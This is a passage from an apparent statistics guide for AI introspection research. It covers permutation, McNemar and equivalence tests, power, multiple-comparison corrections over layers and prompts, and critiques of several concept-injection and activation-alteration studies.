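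Permutation tests also work with scores other than accuracy. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, found that testing a classifier's accuracy can be less likely to detect a difference between two groups than a test designed for that purpose. Accuracy ignores how far each case is from the threshold. If the only question is whether activations differ between injected and control trials, comparing the two sets of activations directly may reveal a difference that a probe's accuracy does not.

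### What each test rejects

The binomial test and the permutation test can give very different p-values because they have different null hypotheses. The binomial null is that each answer has a 25% chance of being right, independently of the others. The permutation null is that the answers are unrelated to the labels, however often the model gives each answer.

In the earlier example, the model always answers "ocean" and 20 of the 40 injections are ocean, so it gets 20 right. The binomial test against 25% gives a p-value of 0.0006. It correctly rejects the claim that each answer had a 25% chance of being right, but this doesn't show that the answers depend on the injected concept. Every shuffle of the labels would also give exactly 20 right answers, so the permutation p-value would be 1. With balanced classes, the binomial null can still be false because the answers are clustered, even if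 they are unrelated to the concepts.

Rejecting the permutation null shows only that the model's answers and the labels are related in a way that raises the score. It doesn't show why they are related, and the injection could produce this result merely by pushing the model towards saying the injected word. A significant total also doesn't show that the model recognises every concept, since recognising one concept well can be enough.

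### Comparing two scores

Suppose two models each answer the same 40 yes-or-no questions about their internal states, with a chance level of 50%. The first gets 26 right (one-sided p = 0.04) and the second gets 24 right (p = 0.13). The scores differ by only two answers, and the Wilson intervals mostly overlap, running from 50% to 78% for the first model and from 45% to 74% for the second. The difference in p-values is therefore not enough to conclude that the first model can do the task and the second cannot.

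The comparison needs its own test, with the null hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, would run from about −16 to +25 percentage points. The data are compatible with the second model being much better or much worse.

When both models answer the same questions, McNemar's test is more precise. It uses only the questions that exactly one model got right, because the rest don't help to distinguish the models. If the models are equally accurate, each of these questions is like a coin toss, with either model equally likely to be the one that was right. Suppose the first model alone was right on 6 questions and the second alone on 4. Ten coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 6–4, either way, about 75% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.75.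 No other pattern of answers could make 26 against 24 significant, because even if the second model was never right where the first was wrong, the split would be 2–0, with a p-value of 0.5.

Pairing can help a lot when the difference is larger. Take two models with scores of 30 and 22 out of 40:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 21 | 9 |
| First model wrong | 1 | 9 |

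An ordinary comparison of 75% with 55% gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.055. McNemar's test, which uses only the 9–1 split among the ten disagreements, gives 0.02. A study with fewer than six disagreements can't get a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because five coin tosses all land the same way 1 time in 16, or about 0.06.

To get an interval from the same idea, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. When the two models tend to do badly on the same questions, the comparison has a lower variance than if they had answered separate questions. In Miller's example, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the variance falls by a third. In the table above, the standard error of the 20-point difference falls from 10.4 points to 7.3. Bowyer and colleagues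 found that in small samples the usual interval for paired differences also contains the true difference less often than it should, and they recommend a Bayesian version. An exact McNemar test avoids the bell-curve approximation but gives only a p-value.

McNemar's test assumes that questions are independent. Five answers sampled from the same prompt are not, so they should not count as five separate disagreements. Researchers can instead compute the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, then run a permutation test that swaps the models' names at random within each prompt. With eight prompts there are 256 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. With four prompts it is 2/16, or 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

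### What follows from a p-value

A p-value doesn't give the probability that the model was guessing, which depends on how plausible guessing was beforehand and on what the alternative predicts. Suppose a reader gives even odds to guessing, with an accuracy of exactly 25%, and to an alternative in which every true accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Guessing produces exactly 18 right answers with probability 0.0029. The alternative makes every score from 0 to 40 equally likely, so it produces 18 with probability 1/41, or 0.024. That is 8.3 times as high, which leaves an 11% probability that the model was guessing. A reader who started 90% sure that it was guessing would still put the probability at 52%.

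Other alternatives would give different figures. A p-value can't settle the question because it doesn't measure how well any explanation besides guessing would predict the data.

An accuracy of 28.6% on 1,000 trials has about the same p-value as 45% on 40 trials. The first result would show a reliable but tiny advantage over guessing, and the second a possibly large advantage that the study measured imprecisely. Readers need the accuracy and its interval to tell these apart.

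A high p-value also isn't evidence that a model is guessing. The model that got 24 out of 40 right had a p-value of 0.13, but its interval extends to 74%, so the result is consistent with a true accuracy of 70% as well as 50%.

One minus the p-value is also not the probability that a repeat would be significant. In the invented study, another 40 independent trials would be significant about 79% of the time if the true accuracy is 45%, but only 31% of the time if it is 35%, both of which are inside the interval.

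There is some evidence on how p-values relate to replication, but it comes from research on people. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that retested 103 published findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About 74% of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one. In three projects, replication meant a significant effect at the 5% level in the same direction as the original. The fourth used much larger samples and required *p* < 0.0001.

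These rates depend on which findings journals published, how many of the tested hypotheses were true and how large the repeat studies were, so one cannot apply them as probabilities to a new result. Two of the projects chose their sample sizes using the original effect sizes, which may have been inflated, so some of their failed replications may be false negatives. Many papers reported only an inequality such as "*p* < 0.05", so Gordon and colleagues used two broad categories. They note that researchers dispute whether p-values measure the strength of evidence at all.

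A single replication often can't settle whether a finding is real either. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) examined the methods used to judge replications of 274 effects in the social sciences. It concluded that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a definite verdict.

Still, the gap between 74% and 28% is a good reason to be wary of results that only just reach significance. Psychologists seem to have become warier. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* analysed 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024 and found that the p-values reported in the typical study have fallen markedly. For the invented study, the p-value is below 0.005 if all 40 answers are independent, 0.007 if they are clustered by prompt and 0.042 if they are clustered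 by concept. One would want to see the result replicated with new concepts before relying on it.

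## Choosing the number of trials and reading a null result

Anyone who repeats the invented study with new concepts has to decide how many trials to run. With too few, the study will often miss a real ability, and when it does detect one, its estimate of that ability will tend to be too high.

### Power

Power is the probability that a study of a given size gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. To calculate it for the exact binomial test, you find the lowest significant score, then add up the probabilities of that score and all higher ones, using the assumed true accuracy instead of the chance level.

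With 40 four-choice trials, a significant result needs at least 16 right answers. A model with a true accuracy of 40% gets 16 right on average, so it reaches that score only a little more than half the time. If the true accuracy is 30%, the study will miss the effect almost nine times out of ten.

| True accuracy | Power with 40 trials | Average accuracy in significant studies | Exaggeration of the advantage over 25% |
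|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 42.6% | 3.5 times |
| 35% | 31% | 43.8% | 1.9 times |
| 40% | 56% | 45.5% | 1.4 times |
| 45% | 79% | 47.9% | 1.1 times |

Reaching 80% power, a common target, takes about 60 trials if the true accuracy is 40% and about 480 if it is 30%, because the number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the advantage over chance. Clustering with the design effect of 2.2 from earlier raises these numbers to about 135 and 1,060.

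If an estimate roughly follows a bell curve, a study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*). The estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its peak, which adds up to 2.8. Multiplying the expected standard error by 2.8 gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that the study has 80% power to find. With 50 injected and 50 control trials and rates near 50%, the difference between the hit rate and the false-positive rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the study can reliably detect only differences of 28 points or more.

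*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example from Miller in which sampling more responses per question reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. It also warns that a small pilot study can underestimate the variance, so a plan that looks adequate may have too little power.

In paired designs, power depends on how many pairs disagree, which researchers don't know in advance. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, raised the number of pairs in its refusal test from 30 to 50 after a power analysis. With 9 disagreements, McNemar's test has 80% power only if the expected split is about 91% to 9%. A 3-to-1 split requires about 30 disagreements, or 60% of the 50 pairs. For any group with fewer than 25 pairs, the protocol's software reports only an interval and doesn't run a test.

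### Why significant results exaggerate

If a model's true accuracy is 30%, a 40-trial study can be significant only by overestimating it, since the lowest significant score is 40%. The significant studies average 42.6%, which is 17.6 points above chance, while the true accuracy is 5 points above chance. Gelman and Carlin call this a magnitude error, or Type M error, and measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect size. They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. When power is below about 10%, significant estimates also often have the wrong sign.

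A large sample can still be too small for the effect being studied. In one of Gelman and Carlin's examples, a survey of 2,972 people, very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

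The assumed effect in a power calculation should therefore come from outside the study. A significant result tends to exaggerate the true effect, so a power calculation based on it tends to exaggerate the power. For example, using the invented study's own 45% gives a power of 79%. But if the true accuracy were 40%, the power would be 56%, and significant studies would still show an average accuracy close to 45%. Even if the true accuracy were 30%, their average would be not far below 45%.

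Gelman and Carlin recommend these calculations before and after data collection. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised to find that Gelman would not use them in practice and values them mainly as rhetoric. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, had explained that the calculations depend on statistical significance, which he considers a bad way to summarize data. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes only results selected for being significant. The average score across all 40-trial studies of a model with a true accuracy of 30% is 30%, so researchers can avoid the exaggeration by reporting all their studies.

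Low power also makes it more likely that a significant finding is false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses about internal states, of which 100 are true, with 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate. They will get 30 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the false ones, so 40% of their significant findings will be true. With 80% power, 64% would be true.

The 10% share of true hypotheses is an assumption, and the 5% false-positive rate varies with the test. With 40 four-choice trials, the rate is 2.6%, which would produce about 23 false findings, and 56% of the significant findings would be true.

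### Planning for precision

Researchers who want to know how accurate a model is, and not only whether it beats chance, can choose the number of trials from the width of the interval they want. For a 95% interval of ±5 points around an accuracy near 50%, the number is

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2,

or 385 trials. An interval of ±10 points needs only 97, because halving the width takes four times as many trials. With a design effect of 2.2, the 385 trials become about 845.

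### When a result is not significant

A score close to chance doesn't show that a model is guessing. If it gets 21 of 40 two-choice questions right, the one-sided p-value is 0.44, but the Wilson interval runs from 37% to 67%, so its true accuracy could still be well above chance. If its true accuracy were 60%, about two out of three studies of this size would fail to find a significant result.

Researchers often treat non-significant results as proof that there is no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of those he checked based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

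*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift between language models, is more careful. It found a difference of 0.009 between two conditions (172 observations, p = 0.46). The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, so the paper concludes that the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect. It estimates that detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as much data. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, from −0.014 to 0.033, supports the same conclusion without a power calculation.

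### Equivalence tests

A study can show that an effect is smaller than some stated size, but not that it is exactly zero. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). Researchers choose a margin *δ*, the largest effect they would consider negligible, and test two null hypotheses, one that the true effect is at least *δ* and the other that it is −*δ* or less. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies between −*δ* and *δ*. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*δ* and *δ*. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on one side.

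With a margin of 10 points around 50%, the model that got 21 out of 40 right is tested against accuracies of 40% and 60%. If its true accuracy were 60%, the probability of scoring 21 or lower would be 0.21, and if it were 40%, the probability of scoring 21 or higher would be 0.07. Neither p-value is below 0.05, so the study can't rule out an accuracy of 60% or 40%. It can't rule out 50% either, so it is inconclusive.

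No score out of 40 could have passed this equivalence test, because even a score of exactly 20 gives a p-value of 0.13 on both sides. If the true accuracy is 50%, showing that it is within 10 points of 50% with 80% power takes about 215 trials, and showing that it is within 5 points takes about 860. A researcher who only wants to rule out accuracy above 60% can drop the test against the lower bound and needs about 155 trials.

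In very large studies, an effect can also be both significant and equivalent, meaning that it is real but negligible.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the reason for choosing the margin. Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, describes a study of whether women's faces become redder during the fertile phase of their cycle, as a signal to men. Their faces did become redder, but by less than men can see, which was enough to reject the hypothesis. The margin for self-reports could similarly be based on how they would be used. Suppose an operator would monitor a model through its self-reports only if the hit rate exceeded the false-positive rate by at least 20 points. The margin would then be 20 points for that difference, or 10 points for balanced accuracy.

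For replications, Lakens cites Simonsohn's proposal to set the threshold at the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. For the invented study, this is an accuracy of about 35.5%. A replication with 100 trials, 2.5 times the original sample, could then try to show that the true accuracy is below this threshold. Success would show that the original study was too small to have found the effect reliably, though the model might still be doing better than guessing.

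When there is no theoretical or practical reason for a particular margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. A small study then has a wide margin, so readers can see how little it can rule out. Researchers should always choose the margin before seeing the data and state it wherever they claim equivalence.

### A null result from eight open-weight models

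In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) applied an equivalence test to models' self-reports. He gave eight open-weight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, questions from twelve standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. He altered their activations at one layer and asked the models whether their computation had changed.

Each question also had a control trial with no alteration. Another control used a random perturbation, meant to disturb the output as much as the main intervention did, to test whether a model noticed the specific change or just any disturbance. Ferrara matched the two disturbances for only one model. He also showed the visible text to a separate, unaltered copy of each model to find out how much an outside reader could infer from it.

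No model's answers distinguished altered trials from control trials. The largest data set has 11,216 pairs of an altered and a control trial, with an AUROC of about 0.5007. For yes-or-no answers,

AUROC = 1/2 + (*H* − *F*)/2,

so the hit rate (*H*) was only 0.14 points higher than the false-positive rate (*F*), which amounts to about 16 more "yes" answers on the 11,216 altered trials than on the same number of controls.

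The 95% interval for d', from 0.0017 to 0.0062, excludes zero, so the effect would be significant in an ordinary test. The equivalence test bounds the advantage below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC with p < 0.0001, and below 0.11 points at the 5% level. Ferrara reported the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one beforehand. This matters little here, because hardly anyone would consider a 0.15-point advantage a useful ability. It would be a serious weakness if the bound were 10 points, because readers could suspect that he had called it negligible to suit the result.

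### How constant answers narrow the bound

All 11,216 pairs come from two models, Qwen2.5-7B (7,570 pairs) and Mistral-7B (3,646). In the smaller eight-model comparison, Qwen's answers indicated no change on every readable trial, altered or control, while Mistral's indicated a change on about nine in ten trials of each type. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and a bootstrap interval of zero width. Ferrara notes that such intervals reflect a lack of variation, not a precise estimate of zero.

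The bound is narrow largely because the models gave nearly the same answer every time. If they had answered "yes" on about half of the trials, independently each time, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.33 points, roughly 15 times what Ferrara's figures imply. The bound at the 5% level would then be about 0.6 points instead of 0.11. An effect of that size would still be small, so the conclusion about the answers themselves does not depend on the extra precision. The pairs also come from only 384 questions, though Ferrara clustered the bootstrap by question to allow for this.

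We can infer much less from the bound about whether the models are sensitive to the alteration. Suppose an alteration raises a model's evidence for "yes" by one standard deviation, but the model's threshold for answering "yes" is so strict that it makes one false claim in 100,000 control trials. It would report only about one in 1,800 alterations. The AUROC of its yes-or-no answers would be 0.5003, well within Ferrara's bound, while the AUROC of the underlying evidence would be 0.76. Ferrara used one fixed system prompt, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a different prompt can turn almost constant denials into frequent detections. Qwen's stated confidence also differed between altered and control trials, even though its answer did not.

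The estimate also depends on the scoring rule. Ferrara dropped every pair with an unreadable answer. When he counted unreadable answers as no evidence of detection, d' went from 0.004 to −0.122, because altered trials produced more of them. Neither result suggests useful detection, but the change is far larger than the equivalence bound, which covers only sampling error under the first rule.

### The positive control and the probes

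A null result means little if the test could not have detected the effect. A positive control is a case where the effect is known to exist, which researchers use to check this. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, using 400 random vectors, and tested it on 100 new ones. It was right on all 100 altered trials and all 100 control trials. (The resulting d' of 5.15 is simply what any perfect score gives with 100 trials of each kind.)

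The fine-tuned model's perfect score shows that the questions, software and scoring can register a correct report. But the model had learned to detect a strong intervention, which replaced activations at the first three positions of the text, so its score doesn't show that the method would pick up a weak ability. A model trained to detect only some of the alterations would test that better.

Ferrara also trained linear probes to tell altered activations from unaltered ones, and reported accuracies of 95.8% for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Each probe had 144 training examples and only 48 held-out ones, so the probes classified 46 and 36 of the 48 correctly.

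| Model | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 of 48 | 95.8% | 86% to 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 36 of 48 | 75.0% | 61% to 85% |

Both results are clearly above chance, and none of 200 probes retrained on shuffled labels did as well for either model. As expected, a probe can find an alteration in the layer where the experimenter made it. The later layers are more informative because a report would have to use information from them. Probes there made no errors on the 48 held-out examples, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

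Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the activations but doesn't reach the model's answer. The evidence supports this for the yes-or-no answers of these two models, with this prompt. It doesn't show what blocks the information. The models may have no mechanism for reporting it, or they may have one that rarely overcomes a strong tendency to give the same answer.

### How far the result reaches

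The evidence for the other six models is much weaker. The eight-model comparison has only 508 usable pairs, between 10 and 94 per model. Llama-3.1-8B has 56 pairs, and its answer was "yes" on half of the altered trials. If the two answers in a pair are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between its hit rate and false-positive rate is about 9 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a true difference of 10 points. Another 1,113 pairs from three models, covering other layers and parts of the network, also gave results close to chance.

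Some models did respond to the random perturbations. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38% of those trials, compared with 7% of trials with the main intervention and 4 of 88 control trials. Ferrara reasonably interprets this as a reaction to general disturbance rather than access to the altered object. But the model's answers still carried information about one kind of alteration, so the null result depends on which intervention the researchers test.

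Ferrara also did not repeat the concept-injection experiments. His main interventions removed or changed existing activations rather than adding a vector for a known concept. A model that can recognise an added "ocean" vector may be unable to notice that part of its processing is missing. The Qwen model in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found detection is also more than twice the size of any model in Ferrara's study. Ferrara's abstract describes the results as showing "the inability of current open-weight models to introspect", but the data support only the narrower claim in his discussion, which is limited to the interventions and models he measured.

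## Searching over layers, prompts and injection strengths

The p-values and power calculations so far assume that researchers chose one test before they saw any results. Few probe or injection studies do this, because nobody knows in advance which layer carries the information or how strong an injection should be, so researchers try many settings and often report the best. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, tried 15 layers and 5 strengths on Qwen and 8 layers and 9 strengths on Llama, 147 settings in total.

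### How a search finds high scores by luck

Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers at the 5% level, and none of them carries any information about the label. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 32 are non-significant is 0.95^32, or 19%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 81%.

The search also inflates the score. With 40 two-choice trials per layer, an uninformative layer gets 20 right on average, but the best of 32 such layers averages about 26.5, or 66%. A single planned test needs 26 right answers to be significant. One uninformative layer reaches that threshold 4% of the time, but at least one of 32 reaches it 73% of the time.

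In the invented study, 18 right out of 40 has a p-value of 0.005 if the researchers planned to test only that setting. If they tried 20 combinations of layer and strength and kept the best, guessing would produce at least one score that high about 9% of the time. The best of 20 uninformative settings would score 38% on average, so the study's 45% should be compared with 38% rather than 25%.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests on neighbouring layers are not. Each layer adds to the activations it receives, so probes on layers 20 and 21 work from similar numbers and tend to get the same examples right by chance. If all 32 layers were exact copies, the search would amount to a single test and do no harm. If they behaved like eight independent groups, the problem would be smaller than with 32 independent layers but still serious, with a 34% chance of a false positive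 and an average best score of 61%.

Injection studies benefit less from this correlation. The model generates new answers for each layer, so random word choice affects each layer's results separately, even if two layers respond to an injection in the same way.

### The dead salmon and double dipping

Neuroscientists faced the same problem on a larger scale. A brain scan divides the head into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then looked for voxels whose signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods.

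Bennett and colleagues used a threshold that was common at the time, p < 0.001 with a minimum group of three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would pass that p-value threshold by chance, and noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, so false positives can form convincing groups. After correction for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed level of 25%. In the journal version, they also checked brain-imaging papers from 2008 in five journals and found that 347 of 490 had made such a correction.

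Using the same data to choose what to analyse and to measure the result is a different error, which this correction may not remove. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called it "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They took scans of people who judged pictures of objects, and selected the voxels that differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but it was just as accurate when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

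The training and test runs were separate, but the researchers had used all of them to select the voxels, so they picked voxels in which the noise happened to agree between the two sets. When they selected voxels using only the training runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

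Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for the number of tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The second comparison was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero, because selecting voxels with high signals in A had favoured those where noise happened to raise the signal in A.

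Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found that 57 had at least one analysis that used the same data to select an effect and to measure it, and they could not tell for another 20. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so they did not conclude that all these papers were wrong. A probe study makes the same mistake if it picks the best layer by its test accuracy and then reports that accuracy. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI models to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon, because several interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

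### Correcting the p-values

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 layers, a layer's result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests (the family-wise error rate) at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer significant results. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. Every result before that point is significant.

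The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It uses the same sorted list, but the limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is *k* × 0.05/*m*. The last p-value in the list that is within its limit counts as significant, and so do all those before it. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation.

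Here are both methods applied to seven layers with 40 two-choice trials each:

| Right answers | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 29 | 0.0032 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| 28 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 27 | 0.0192 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| 26 | 0.0403 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| 22 | 0.3179 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| 20 | 0.5627 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

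Without correction, five layers are significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four, Holm keeps three and Bonferroni keeps two.

### The permutation test on the maximum score

Neither Bonferroni's method nor Holm's takes advantage of the correlation between layers, so both can be stricter than necessary. A permutation test on the highest score adjusts to the correlation automatically:

1. Score every layer with the true labels and note the highest score.
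2. Shuffle the labels once, score every layer with this same shuffle, and note the highest score again.3. Repeat step 2 many times and compute the p-value as in the permutation test for a single score, but from these highest scores.

Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains why this works. The set contains at least one false positive exactly when the highest score crosses the threshold by chance. So if the highest score would cross a threshold by chance 5% of the time, the probability of any false positive is also limited to 5%. Researchers can compare every layer with this threshold, not just the best one.

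Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlation between them. Brain researchers permute whole images for the same reason, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes. With 40 two-choice trials and 32 independent layers, the best layer needs 30 correct answers to reach significance, the same as with a Bonferroni correction. It needs 29 if the layers behave like eight independent groups, and 26 if they are exact copies of each other.

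The scores have to be comparable between settings. A setting with only five usable answers can easily reach 100% by luck, and so have the highest score in many of the shuffles. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes using the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest score, which accounts for such differences between settings.

### Choosing on some concepts and scoring on others

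Correcting the p-value doesn't correct the score. If the best of 32 layers gets 30 out of 40 right, the result is significant after correction, but 75% is probably too high an estimate of that layer's accuracy.

Held-out concepts solve both problems. The researchers divide their concepts at random into two sets and try as many layers, strengths and wordings as they like on one set. They then fix every choice, run the best setting once on the other set, and report that score with an ordinary confidence interval and p-value. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow any amount of exploration in the first set, as long as nobody returns to it after seeing any of the second. In a probe study that uses cross-validation, the researchers must repeat the selection within each fold.

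The price of each method depends on how many layers carry information. Suppose only one of 32 independent layers does, with a true accuracy of 70%:

| Design | Right answers needed | Chance of finding the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Test that layer alone, as planned, on 40 trials | 26 of 40 | 81% |
| Test all layers on 40 trials, with Bonferroni or the maximum score | 30 of 40 | 31% |
| Choose a layer on 20 trials, test it on the other 20 | 15 of 20 | 17% |
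| Choose a layer on 40 trials, test it on 40 new ones | 26 of 40 | 55% |

Splitting a small data set works poorly because 20 trials identify the right layer only about 41% of the time and leave only 20 for the test. Collecting new trials for the test works much better. In an injection study, testing 32 layers on 40 trials each already takes 1,280 trials, so another 40 at the chosen layer add about 3%. Enlarging the whole search to restore 80% power would take about 90 trials at every layer.

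Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg do hardly any better than Bonferroni in this example, because all three set the same limit for the smallest p-value. Benjamini-Hochberg helps more when many layers are informative. If ten of the 32 layers get at least 28 right, all ten pass. A layer with a true accuracy of 70% gets at least 28 right 58% of the time, but gets the 30 that Bonferroni requires only 31% of the time.

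Benjamini-Hochberg is the most suitable method for an exploratory study meant to identify layers for closer examination, because a few false leads do little harm. The maximum-score test is suited to testing the claim that at least one layer works, especially if no new data are available. The main accuracy figure should come from concepts that were not used to choose the setting.

### A search on 500 concepts

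*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran most of its experiments on the version of Gemma3-27B trained as an assistant, which has 62 layers. It compared injection layers on all 500 concepts and chose layer 37 and strength 4 because this setting had the highest introspection rate, the share of injected trials on which the model both claims a detection and names the concept. It then used this setting on the same concepts for most of its other experiments.

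The detection rate there was 38.2%, with no false positives. Picking the best setting probably raised this figure only slightly. Each concept had 100 trials, and the standard error of the average rate is about 1.5 points even if each concept counts as a single observation. If 30 settings had been equally good, with independent errors, the highest measured rate would have been about two standard errors, or 3 points, too high. The same search on 50 concepts would have inflated the rate by about 10 points.

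The choice of setting matters more when comparing two versions of the model. When the researchers removed a refusal-related direction from the activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They measured this at strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. But the unaltered model's detection rate was 38.2% at strength 4. Compared with that rate, the gain in detection is about 26 percentage points instead of 53, or 18 after subtracting false positives.

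The repeated comparison covered five models at several layers and strengths, with only 10 control trials for each setting. The largest gain in any one setting is a poor guide to the typical gain. For OLMo-3.1-32B, the largest gain was 14.6 points, at strength 8, while the average gain at strength 2 was negligible. For Gemma, the largest gain was 58.2 points and the average gain at strength 2 was 32.9. The difference in strength may explain part of the gap for OLMo.

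#### The split at 32%

To study why the model detects some concepts and not others, the researchers split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, as described earlier. They chose this threshold after trying many. For each one, they trained a linear classifier to predict a concept's group from its vector, and they kept the threshold with the best cross-validated F1, a score that combines precision and hit rate. The classifier's balanced accuracy at that threshold was 75.6%, which is probably a little too high because they chose the threshold using the same concepts.

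A second analysis avoids the problem. The researchers predicted each concept's detection rate instead of dividing the concepts at the 32% threshold, and they scored the method on data they hadn't used to tune it. The vectors explained 44.4% of the variance in detection rates, so the conclusion that a concept's vector helps predict its detection rate doesn't depend on the threshold.

Splits like this are also subject to regression to the mean. A high measured rate is likely to be partly luck, so it will tend to fall when someone measures it again, and low rates will tend to rise. Suppose every concept had a true detection rate of 38% and a study measured each with 10 trials. Dividing the concepts at a measured rate of 32% would give groups that averaged 49% and 24%. On new trials, both groups would average 38%.

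With 100 trials per concept, using the same trials to define and compare the groups of concepts has only a small effect. If all 500 concepts had the same true detection rate, their measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, but the model never detected 63 of them and detected 55 at least 90% of the time. The groups' rates were also stable, at 66.1% and 8.8% in one experiment and 65.3% and 9.2% in another. A study with 10 trials per concept would need to use separate trials to define the groups and to compare them.

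#### What the researchers held out

In one experiment, the researchers did use different concepts for training and testing. They trained a single vector to make the model report injections more accurately when it was added to the activations on every trial. They used 400 concepts for training and the other 100 for testing. Detection rose by 74.7 points and the introspection rate by 54.7, still with no false positives.

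But they tried the vector at many layers and reported layer 29 because it gave the largest gains on those same 100 concepts. So although the concepts weren't used to make the vector, they were used to choose the layer. Choosing the layer this way might have added several points, but it can't explain a gain of 75. The gain is also specific to the injection task. When the researchers tested whether the model could recognise replies that someone else had written for it, the vector lowered its success rate from 36.3% to 16.1%.

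The study also searched for internal features (patterns of activation) that explain how detection works. It ranked features by how strongly they pushed the model towards answering "no" and selected the top 200. Injecting a concept normally weakens these features. When the study restored them to their levels without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no measurable effect. Testing the features by intervention gives stronger evidence than the ranking alone, but the test would need repeating on new concepts to show whether the same 200 features matter there too.

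### Less visible choices

Researchers usually report a search over layers, but other choices can change the result just as much, and readers may never learn about the alternatives.

Prompt wording can change the false positive rate. The injection prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* contains a trial number, and the rate of zero false positives holds for numbers 1 to 10. The researchers found that "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples. They disclosed this in an appendix, but a team that used only low numbers would not have noticed it. The abstract reports no false positives "across diverse prompts and dialogue formats", although two of the seven prompts and two of the six formats produced more false positives.

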